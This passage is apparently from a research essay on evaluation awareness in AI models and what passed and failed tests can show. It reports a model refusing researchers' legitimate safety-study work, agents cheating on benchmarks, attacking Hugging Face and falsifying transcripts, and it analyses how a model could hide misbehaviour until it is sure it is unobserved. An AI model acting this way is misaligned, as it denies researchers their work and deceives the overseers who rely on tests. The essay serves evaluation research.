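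It is also unclear which belief the steering changed. The judge distinguished between the belief that the user is testing the model and the belief that the scenario has no real consequences. Abdelnabi and Salem trained the probe only on the first, but the steering changed both, and the two often appear in the same sentence of reasoning. They may well have opposite effects on behaviour. In some passages, the model suspects that the user is checking its compliance and decides to stay firm. In others, it notes that the blog in question is fake and concludes that writing the post is safe. A model would look safer in tests if the first thought dominated and less safe if the second did.

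The unmodified models also complied far more often with tasks naming invented universities than with those naming real ones (69.7% against 36.2% for QwQ-32B). Only the name differs, so this comparison is also an experiment, and it needs no access to the model's internals. But the difference in compliance may not be due to test awareness. Forging a transcript from a university that does not exist does less harm than forging one from Stanford, so a model might reasonably treat the two requests differently even if it did not suspect a test. In terms of f(x, z), changing the name alters both the request x and the context signal z.

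All three models are open, have about 32 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic runs experiments of this kind on its own closed models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness during automated audits and tests of agentic misalignment, deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Anthropic judges that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour is about as low as its predecessor's, but it bases this on the whole assessment, much of it ordinary testing, so the judgement does not isolate the effect of recognising a test.

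### Editing what the model has written

A researcher can also edit a model's reasoning, by inserting a sentence such as "this is probably a test" or deleting one that the model wrote, and then let the model continue. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

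Both can be right, since one group measured covert actions and the other measured answers. A model may give much the same answer whoever is asking, even though its willingness to act behind the user's back depends heavily on whether anyone is watching. The result from Knecht and colleagues is still a reason not to treat every remark about testing as a sign of a spoiled test, because most answers from the models they examined would apparently have been much the same without the remark.

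Editing a model's text may have a small effect even if recognising a test has a large one. If the model has inferred from the prompt that it is in a test, deleting the sentence in which it says so leaves the prompt in place, so the model can draw the same inference again or act on it without comment.

The model organism that Donnelly and colleagues trained shows that behaviour can follow recognition with almost no trace in the reasoning. They started from Qwen3.5-27B and trained it on invented documents about a family of models, the X100 series, which put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop writing about evaluation in its reasoning. They then ran it with a system prompt that identified it as an X100 model, and in some conditions added a statement about the situation:

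| Share of answers with the § sign | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

On HarmBench, a single statement changed how often the behaviour occurred from almost never to almost always, yet the model's reasoning contained almost no mention of being evaluated. A researcher who wanted to delete such remarks from the reasoning would find very few.

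The model took MMLU's exam format as a sign of evaluation even when the system prompt described the situation as deployment. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that it treated evaluation and deployment as compatible, since a developer can evaluate a deployed model. Telling a model that an interaction is real may therefore not remove its suspicion if the rest of the prompt outweighs that statement.

The model organism also gives a reason to be careful about which remarks count as awareness. Donnelly and colleagues compared its § signs with the remarks that the original Qwen3.5-27B made on the same 3,176 prompts, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The signs correlated with remarks that a prompt looked like a test question (0.42), but not with remarks that someone might be evaluating the model (−0.09). The second kind, which safety testers usually worry about, occurred mostly on safety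 tests.

The researchers built this dependence deliberately, and the behaviour is harmless. It mostly failed to carry over to agentic tasks. When the system prompt announced an evaluation, the model produced the sign in only 6.3% of cases on AgentHarm, where it has tools to use, and in 0.4% on a second set of agentic tasks. Donnelly and colleagues think these tasks were too different from the benchmark-style prompts used in training for the habit to transfer. A model's behaviour may therefore depend on context in chat but not when it works as an agent, or the reverse.

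### Tests of sabotage that found none

Souly and colleagues used their simulations to look for sabotage of safety research by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5. An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of the flagged runs and judged each of these a false alarm, usually because the model had given a sensible reason for an imperfect choice. They found no confirmed case of sabotage in any of the four models.

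This result cannot settle whether test awareness matters. A sabotage rate of 0%, whether or not the model suspects a test, is consistent with a model that never sabotages anything and with one that would do so only when confident that nobody would catch it. Souly and colleagues name the second possibility as a limitation.

The refusals are more informative, since they were frequent enough to vary. Turning on Sonnet 4.5's reasoning raised the share of runs in which it mentioned testing by about ten percentage points, but hardly affected how often it refused. With the pre-release Opus 4.5, reasoning raised that share by about four points, and refusals fell slightly. If these models refused because they suspected a test, more suspicion should have led to more refusals. The comparison is rough, because a model that reasons in writing has more room to voice a suspicion it would have had anyway.

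The refusals also occurred in real use. While working on the study, one researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text that contained descriptions of the test scenarios. It declined, saying it did not want to assist research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. Another time, a researcher wanted to alter transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher supplied a written justification, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even then. Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal. But because the cases occurred outside tests, they provide evidence that test results cannot, and they suggest that this behaviour, at least, was not just a response to being tested.

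### Recognition that makes behaviour worse

The DeepSeek and QwQ results for simple forgeries suggest the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well because it has spotted a test. In two incidents from 2026, more capable models also did things in tests that their developers did not want.

The first involved BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model came to suspect that its question was from a benchmark, identified which one, and obtained the answers instead of researching the question. The score therefore did not measure the skill the benchmark was meant to test.

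The effect on the score was small. Anthropic's corrected system card lists 11 questions that the model, working with several copies of itself, had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran these questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Recognising the test explains only part of this drop. According to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's account, most of the 11 cases came from ordinary leaks of the answers into papers and blog posts, and the model inferred that it was in an evaluation in only two. Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score when working alone fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

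Two runs out of more than a thousand are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a current model can go from suspecting a test to exploiting it without anyone having trained it to. This behaviour has no exact counterpart in deployment, because a user who asks an obscure question has no answer key for the model to find.

The second incident caused harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher, found that roughly 700 agents took part. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the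 automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

These agents knew they were in an evaluation, but this did not make them more careful. They recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They also acted on the expectation that the scorer would check how they had reached a solution, but according to METR, OpenAI had not implemented that check. To predict a model's behaviour, a tester may therefore need to know how the model expects to be graded, even if that expectation is wrong.

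The incident also affects the accuracy of the record. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A model that acts on its beliefs about the scorer can therefore make the record inaccurate as well as violate the fixed-oracle assumption.

METR inferred the agents' motives from what the agents wrote. To get through the volume of material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, and they describe these AI agents as often unreliable. It is well documented that the agents under study wanted to pass, formed theories about the scorer, and then launched an attack to test those theories. But no one has compared them with agents that had the same impossible tasks and no scorer, and it is unknown how much less harm they would have done in ordinary work. A deployed agent would be in a rather similar position if its work had to pass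 an automatic check before a customer accepted it.

### Dependence, size and strategy

Abdelnabi and Salem's steering experiments on three 32-billion-parameter models provide evidence that the models' behaviour depends on something closely tied to test awareness. On the forgery tasks, some changes were only a few points and the rest ranged from about 7 to 30 points. The researchers detected no change on the other harmful requests. Knecht and colleagues' results make it doubtful that effects near 30 points are typical of open models. For the newest closed models, outsiders have mostly correlations, individual incidents and the developers' own experiments. This evidence shows that some of these models act on the knowledge that they are being tested, but it does not give a reliable estimate of b − a for any of them.

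Steering narrows down the mechanism. Because the prompt stays the same, a change in behaviour cannot come from format or wording, as it can when a researcher rewrites a benchmark question. But this does not show that the dependence is strategic. A model trying to look safe would comply less when it believed it was being tested, and two of the three models complied more. Their behaviour is easier to explain if they had learned that fictional requests do no harm. Only Qwen3-32B complied less, and side effects of the steering could also explain that.

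The evidence for strategy is much stronger in the two incidents, where models pursued a passing score through many steps and changed their plans based on what they believed about the grading. But they were trying to do well on the test they were taking. Neither incident shows a model holding back bad behaviour during tests so that it can misbehave after release. The model with thresholds of 4 and 8 represents that case if its switch is deliberate.

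Recognising a test makes some models look safer and others less safe, so testers cannot treat every measured failure rate as a minimum and demand a margin of safety on top. With QwQ-32B, they would be adding that margin to a figure that is already too high. With Qwen3-32B, if Abdelnabi and Salem's reading is correct, compliance in real use could be twice what the test shows.

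## What do passed and failed tests still show?

A failed test shows that the model's weights can produce that failure, and no number of later passes changes this. A pass shows only that the model did not fail on this input, in this run, under test conditions. Equivalence queries have the same asymmetry, since a single counterexample refutes a hypothesis.

Santos-Grueiro makes much the same practical distinction. Tests can uncover particular failures, measure how well good behaviour survives known changes to the input, and provide evidence that a behaviour does not occur under evaluation, but they cannot distinguish two models that behave alike in the tests and differently elsewhere. How much a pass shows therefore depends on how different behaviour elsewhere can be, and part of that question has a mathematical answer. Failures and capability scores also need some qualification.

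### Failures in a scene the model takes for fiction

Strictly, a failed test shows only the value of f(x, test). If the model with separate thresholds for tests and deployment answers prompt 5 in a test, that rules out test thresholds 1 through 5 but leaves all nine deployment thresholds possible. The model may have answered because it thought the scene was made up, a possibility that *EvalDetectBench* mentions. QwQ-32B may be an example, since it forged documents from invented universities almost twice as often as documents from real ones.

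A failure that occurs only when a model thinks it is being tested still matters in deployment, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test. In *EvalDetectBench*'s six-judge experiment, the judges mistook real coding sessions for tests about half the time. If a model makes this mistake as often, and fails in 6% of the interactions it takes for tests but in no others, it will fail in about 3% of real coding sessions.

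A model's belief that a scenario is unreal can also be a fault in itself. Some agents attacked out-of-scope targets in cyber-security evaluations. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that whether an honest belief that the targets were simulated or in scope would excuse them depends on how reasonable the belief was, given what the agents knew about such evaluations and what they saw. It adds that past models have repeatedly voiced similar false beliefs in pursuit of success at a task. A tester who dismisses a failure because the model thought its action was harmless is relying on the model to judge harm correctly.

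### Capability scores as floors and ceilings

In a capability test, it is success that shows what the weights can produce, so a high score is normally a floor under the model's ability. This holds only if the model did the work that the test was meant to measure. METR (2026) had trouble with this condition when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of its tasks. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half of the time. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

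| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest is the closest to a lower bound because it gives no credit for cheating, but its confidence interval extends down to five hours.

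A low score does not establish the limit of a model's ability either, because the model may underperform. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by van der Weij and colleagues, who induced language models to do badly on chosen evaluations while keeping their general capabilities. If a model answers 30% of the questions correctly on an exam about dangerous chemistry, the tester cannot tell from the score whether it did not know the other answers or withheld them. On a long exam with four options per question, a score far below 25% would be evidence of knowledge, since guessing is unlikely to produce so few correct answers.

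### The largest gap that the inputs allow

A model's response depends only on its input, so it cannot treat tests and deployment differently unless the inputs differ. This puts a limit on how misleading a pass can be. Let s be a complete input, including both the request and the context signal. Let P(s) be its probability in tests, Q(s) its probability in deployment, and g(s) the probability that the model fails on it. Then

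failure rate in deployment − failure rate in tests = Σ_s [Q(s) − P(s)] × g(s)

To make this difference as large as possible, a model would always fail on inputs that are more common in deployment and never fail on the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. Swapping the roles of tests and deployment gives the same limit in the other direction, so

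|failure rate in deployment − failure rate in tests| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states the general inequality and uses it to study software that tries to identify AI-written essays. A made-up example shows how it works for a model under test:

| Kind of input | Share of tests | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| States how someone will grade the answer | 50% | 5% |
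| Could be either | 45% | 45% |
| Comes with a long, untidy project history | 5% | 50% |

The total variation distance here is 0.45. A model that fails only on inputs with an untidy history fails in 5% of tests and 50% of real interactions, and this 45-point gap is the largest that the distance allows. At the same distance, a model that fails only on the ambiguous inputs fails equally often in both, so its test results are accurate.

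Better reasoning cannot increase the distance, because any conclusion the model reaches about its situation must come from the input. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a finance paper about models that rank shares, uses this principle to show that no score computed from market data can separate two market conditions better than the data themselves do. It also states that if equal numbers of inputs come from two sources, the best possible classifier identifies the source correctly with probability ½(1 + TV). For the inputs in the table, that is 72.5%.

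The distance includes every difference between tests and deployment, including differences in the requests people send. A set of unusual requests can therefore be far from real use even if nothing in it suggests a test.

The input also has to include everything the model sees before it acts, which matters in long interactions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) analyses how the distance between two sources grows as a detector collects more samples from one of them. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. If that distance is 0.1 for a single message, detection takes roughly a hundred messages. Messages in one conversation are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but an agent that works on a project for days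 may recognise real use much better than a model that answers one question.

### The same limit in terms of information

Santos-Grueiro expresses the limit through mutual information, written I, which measures how much the input reveals about whether it comes from a test or from deployment. With equal numbers of both,

TV ≤ √(2I)

where I is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Full knowledge of which setting applies is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Santos-Grueiro's argument starts from the fact that the model's action cannot carry more information about the setting than the input does. He then converts this information into a limit on how far the distributions of actions in the two settings can differ.

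If the input is a single signal that identifies the setting correctly 75% of the time, I is 0.13 nats and the formula gives a limit of 0.51, close to the true distance of 0.50. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.86 and the true distance is 0.80. Above about 95% accuracy, I exceeds half a nat and the formula gives a limit greater than 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

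The formula requires equal numbers of test and non-test interactions. In his follow-up paper, Santos-Grueiro multiplies it by the largest possible loss and assumes only that the proportion of tests is fixed. But suppose that 1% of interactions are tests and the model recognises every one. The input then provides at most 0.056 nats of information on average about whether an interaction is a test, because there was little uncertainty to begin with. The formula would give a limit of 0.33, although the true distance is 1. The result also requires the same action to count as equally harmful in both settings.

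For long interactions, I is generally too hard to calculate, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. AUROC is easier to measure.

### What an AUROC of 0.89 implies

In the *EvalDetectBench* comparison of 12 judges, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.89. Research on detectors of AI-generated content shows how to convert an AUROC into a distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves a limit on the AUROC of any detector, and *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) gives the full derivation.

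AUROC is the area under a curve called the ROC curve. Suppose a judge gives every transcript a score, and the tester treats scores above some cut-off as "test". For each cut-off, the curve plots the share of tests above it, y, against the share of real interactions above it, x. Having a score above the cut-off is an event, so its probabilities in the two settings cannot differ by more than the total variation distance. The curve must therefore stay below both x + TV and 1, which limits the area:

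AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Solving for the distance gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)). For an AUROC of 0.89, the distance is at least 0.53.

This minimum holds whatever the shape of the curve. If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, the distributions of scores for tests and real interactions also differ by at most 2 × 0.89 − 1 = 0.78. The inputs themselves may differ by more, in ways that this judge did not detect or did not report.

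A model with Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests could therefore, in principle, fail at least 53 percentage points more often in deployment than in tests. It would have to fail whenever its score was on the "real use" side of the best cut-off and behave well otherwise. But the AUROC is not evidence that any model does this. In the earlier formula, the gap is (r − f) × (b − a), and only r − f depends on how well the model recognises tests. If r − f is 0.53 and the model fails 8 points more often when it thinks an interaction is real, the gap is 4.2 points.

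The 0.53 is also specific to two collections of transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* warns that its deployment transcripts, which come from public sources, are unlikely to match any developer's real traffic.

An AUROC is of little use for proving that a gap is small, because it puts a minimum on the distance and a safety guarantee needs a maximum. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of tests, and the tester wants to conclude from a limit on the distance alone that it fails in at most 1.1% of real interactions. The distance must then be no more than 0.01, which means that no possible judge could score above 0.51. Finding one judge that scores 0.51 would not prove that the distance is this small, since another judge might score higher.

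### How many tests pass for real use?

The distance limits the gap in failure rates but does not tell a tester how many queries it would take to notice one. Srivastava addresses this with a model that has a trigger, an internal condition that switches on unsafe behaviour. For an evaluation-aware model, the trigger can be its judgement that an interaction is real. His symbols then have these meanings:

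- **ε** is the share of test queries that the model takes for real use.
- **δ** is the share of real use that it recognises as real.
- **L** is the difference in loss between interactions it takes for real and the rest, which here means the difference in failure rates.

He first considers a passive tester, who draws m queries independently from a fixed set of tests and uses the responses to estimate the failure rate in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error in the worst case is at least

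(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves unsafely only when it judges an interaction to be real. The two models respond identically to every query that the unsafe model judges to be a test. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, all m queries are of this kind, and the tester cannot tell the models apart. Their failure rates in deployment differ by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two rates is off by at least δL/2. A tester with no information picks the wrong side half the time, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

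Suppose the model takes one test in 10,000 for real use, so ε is 0.0001. Let δ be 80% and L be 50 percentage points. The unsafe model then fails at least 40 points more often in deployment than the safe one, and the bound works out as follows:

| Test queries | Chance that the model takes none for real use | Expected error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.0 points |
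| 10,000 | 36.8% | 3.7 points |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 0.5 points |

These minimums are conservative. If a tester gets no informative responses, their best guess is halfway between the two models, which is wrong by 20 points for either.

Srivastava also calculates how many queries a tester needs for a good chance that the model mistakes at least one for real use. For a 95% chance, ln(20)/ε queries are enough, or about 3/ε, which is about 30,000 when ε is 0.0001. He states in his theorem that detection requires this many queries, but he proves only that this many are enough, and the exact number needed is slightly lower.

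With ε at 0.17, the formula gives 18 queries, and an exact calculation gives 17. The 0.17 comes from *EvalDetectBench*, where three leading judges answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average on a subset of the benchmarks. It is a rough stand-in for ε, because it is based on answers to direct questions rather than on what the models believed while doing the tasks. The average also includes benchmarks on which these judges answered "test" every time, and for those ε may be close to zero.

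A model that takes a test for real use may still pass it. If the model fails in only 10% of the interactions it takes for real, a tester needs ten times as many queries to see a failure as if it failed in all of them, about 180 when ε is 0.17 and 300,000 when ε is 0.0001. The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being taken for real. If the model always takes the same 17% of prompts for real and never the others, the tester needs to try many different prompts.

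### Testers who choose their queries

A tester usually does not have to draw queries blindly. A red team can study each response and choose its next prompt accordingly. Srivastava's bound for such a tester is

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

This is much weaker, because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. With ε at 0.0001 and L at 50 points, it never exceeds 0.00125 percentage points.

This is because Srivastava scatters the unsafe models' triggers at random over all possible inputs. Every new query then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, so no strategy helps the tester. But real users' inputs also hit a trigger with probability ε on average, so a tester who misses the triggers is only slightly wrong about how safe the model is in deployment. Srivastava acknowledges this and notes that a large difference between δ and ε requires information to be available in deployment that the tester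 lacks.

The bound therefore does not rule out finding prompts that a model takes for real use. Signs of real use are not randomly distributed, and a tester can try to reproduce them. The UK AI Security Institute thinks a key next step for its sabotage tests is methods that optimise for finding failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models could behave unsafely throughout deployment even though no efficient black-box tester could tell them from safe ones. All his results concern the worst models he can construct, and he says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. A tester who can inspect a model's internals faces a different bound, which does not depend on ε.

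### A model that waits until it is sure

The following is reasoning and arithmetic, not an experimental result. A model that recognises tests imperfectly will mistake some for real use and behave in them as it does in deployment. If ε is 0.17 and the model fails in 10% of the interactions it takes for real use, it fails in at least 1.7% of tests. A few hundred varied tests will probably reveal this, provided the tester reads the individual failures and not only the majority results.

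The exception is a model that departs from its test behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in real use. Santos-Grueiro describes such a policy, in which the model behaves safely whenever it puts the probability of a test above some threshold. If the threshold is very low, even a slight suspicion of a test makes the model behave safely. This makes ε tiny, but it also lowers δ, because the model behaves safely in every real interaction that leaves it in doubt.

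How much harm such a model could do depends on how much real use it can recognise while almost never mistaking a test for real use. AUROC does not report this. The following three hypothetical models all have an AUROC of 0.89 and a concave ROC curve. For each, the table gives the share of real use it can recognise (δ) at two rates of mistaking tests for real use (ε):

| What the model can tell apart | δ when ε = 0.01% | δ when ε = 1% |
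|---|---|---|
| 78% of real interactions have a feature that no test has, and the rest look like tests | 78% | 78% |
| Scores follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width | 2.4% | 28% |
| 78% of tests are obvious, and the rest look like real use | 0.05% | 4.5% |

If all three misbehave only when they are this certain, the model in the top row can misbehave in most real interactions but rarely in tests, while the model in the bottom row can misbehave in about one real interaction in 2,200. A cautious model's opportunity to misbehave depends mainly on whether real use has features that tests lack. Spotting obvious tests helps it much less, because the other tests still look like deployment.

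Researchers who study privacy attacks have the same problem with AUROC. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting how many training records an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One well-known attack identified none at 0.1%. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks that both have an AUROC of about 0.81 on a set of images, and finds that one identifies many more training records than the other at very low false positive rates.

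A benchmark of evaluation awareness could report the corresponding figure, but it would need far more data. *EvalDetectBench* reports accuracy, AUROC, and a related summary of precision and recall. Its 413 test transcripts are too few to study rare mistakes. Even if a model mistook none of them for real use, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is below about 0.7%. Showing that ε is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a mistake. The judges' scores are also too coarse, since five yes-or-no questions give only six possible scores.

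A model might not be this cautious. Fragile dependence on context gives no reason to expect such caution, but a strategic model would have a reason to wait until it was nearly certain. It would also need to judge its own certainty reliably, and passing up opportunities would limit the harm it could do. Long interactions would weaken that limit by giving the model more chances to become sure.

### Claims a tester can and cannot make

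The numbers in this table are examples, with 95% confidence where a claim gives a rate:

| Evidence | The tester may claim | The tester may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful reply, correctly recorded | "These weights can produce this reply to this input." | "The model gives such replies in deployment at the rate we measured." |
| No failures in 3,000 queries drawn at random from a test set | "On queries like these, in test conditions, the model fails less than 0.1% of the time." | "It fails less than 0.1% of the time in deployment." |
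| The same result, with good evidence that the model took a random 500 of the queries for real use | "When it takes queries like these for real use, it fails less than 0.6% of the time." | "It has no behaviour that it saves for cases where it is almost certain." |
| A high capability score, after a check for cheating | "The model can do at least this much." | "It can do no more than this." |
| A low capability score | "We did not get more out of the model with these methods." | "The model lacks the capability." |

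The third row depends on evidence that testers seldom have, because a model that does not mention testing may still suspect it.

Developers' broader claims also draw on evidence besides tests. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". The report relies partly on alignment audits, and Anthropic says it believes the model is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Without this premise, the audits would support only claims about behaviour during audits.

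METR (2026) reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results, and it noted some low-severity misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed. Redwood Research suggests that developers could test the premise by measuring how well a model notices that it is being audited and how well it can conceal its reasoning from monitors. A clean audit should count for less the better the model is at both.

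## Can tests be made to look like real use?

An audit that finds no problems would be stronger evidence if the model were less likely to notice it was being tested. Testers write much of the model's input, so they can try to give the context signal z the values it has in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) lists this approach as one mitigation, along with limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. Testers can make their invented scenarios more realistic or reuse material from real conversations.

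### Scenarios with fewer giveaways

In Petri, Anthropic's simulation tool, a model called the auditor plays the user and improvises most of the scene from a short description. It tends to leave clues that the scene is a test, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and chances to misbehave that look planted.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) removes such clues in two ways. A second model checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios, adding specific names and places, deleting hints that nobody was watching, and moving the opportunity to misbehave later. Together, these changes cut verbalised awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

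Anthropic measured only stated recognition of the tests. It expects unstated recognition to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much. After the changes, several models also took unrequested action less often. The transcripts suggest that some had missed the better-hidden opportunities to act, so a drop in misbehaviour after such a rewrite is hard to interpret.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure how well a judge model recognizes tests by showing it pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for real use, so random guessing would give 50%. They gave the Petri auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for five scenarios in which a model has to fix code that cannot pass its tests,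 and the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before. Its cheating may not depend on recognising a test, or the scenarios may still not be realistic enough to change its behaviour. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% confident about their situation.

More recent models are harder to fool. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two methods. In the first, called critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticises each action that the auditor drafts, the auditor revises it, and another copy picks the version that looks more like deployment. The main experiment ran two rounds of this in four parallel chains for every action. The second method runs the tested model inside the actual coding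 software it would use in deployment, such as Claude Code, while the auditor controls what it sees. Copies of the tested model also served as the judges:

| Tested model | Original audits | With critique refinement | Original coding audits | With real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
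| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even at the best of these win rates, tests differ substantially from real use in ways a model could detect. The earlier formula that converts an AUROC into a minimum total variation distance also applies to choices between pairs, and a win rate of 26% implies a distance of at least 0.28.

Critique refinement also makes audits follow their intended scenarios less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the GPT-5.5 audits fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on this measure. GPT-5.5 also behaved less worryingly in the refined audits. In the original audits it sometimes took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, typically when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions. Sonnet 4.6 behaved more worryingly in the refined audits because it went along with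 harm hidden in routine work, whereas it had refused when the original audits made the harm explicit. For both models, refinement changed the request x as well as the signal z, so the difference in behaviour is weak evidence of the effect of recognising a test.

The same problem affects *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), which rewrites test prompts and uses a probe to score how much they look like real use. After the rewriting, refusals rose by 12.82%, and deception by Claude Opus 4.1 fell by 29.11%. These changes were larger where the probe score improved more, which suggests that models had behaved differently because they recognized the tests, but other effects of the rewording could also explain the changes.

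### When the task gives the test away

Realistic prompts and tools help little if the scenario itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues used a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With real system prompts and tools, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar result for chats. A prompt generator made individual messages harder to tell from real ones, but whole audits were still recognisable by their narrative structure and the harmfulness of the scenario.

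To separate the task from the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and simulated everything after it. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, even with these real first messages. In a similar exercise with older models, Souly and colleagues had found that most judges did no better than chance. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but Ahlqvist and colleagues also compared each simulation with the real session on the same task, which probably makes differences easier to see.

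A dangerous test scenario only has to look like the same danger in real use, though, not like an everyday coding session. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to compare real transcripts, it tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. Souly and colleagues argued that if the same suspicion arises in deployment, test behaviour may still be a fair guide. Testers cannot check whether it does in situations that have hardly ever occurred, such as an AI system having a real opportunity to sabotage safety research, because there are few or no real transcripts to compare.

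Realistic scenarios partly restore the fixed-oracle assumption for ordinary tasks, but how far they do so for dangerous tasks is unknown. They don't improve repeatability or accuracy, which still depend on repeated runs and good judges.

### New replies to real conversations

Another approach starts from past conversations with users. Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed it in December 2025 as "production evaluations", and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* develops it further. OpenAI picks a random user message from recent traffic, deletes everything after it, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic to check whether the earlier grades predicted its behaviour.

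Drawing test cases at random from real use is close to Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query, which uses random samples from the distribution that matters. Both the request and the context signal then come from real use.

OpenAI measured recognition with GPT-5.2, and the results for regenerated conversations were close to those for real ones:

| Material | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
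|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Regenerated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 may be able to tell the first two rows apart despite their similar rates. A judge might call 5% of each set a test and still be able to pick out the regenerated conversation from most pairs if asked. The comparison also used GPT-5.2 replies in GPT-5.2's own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and *EvalDetectBench* found that regenerating the last few messages does not remove traces of the original writer.

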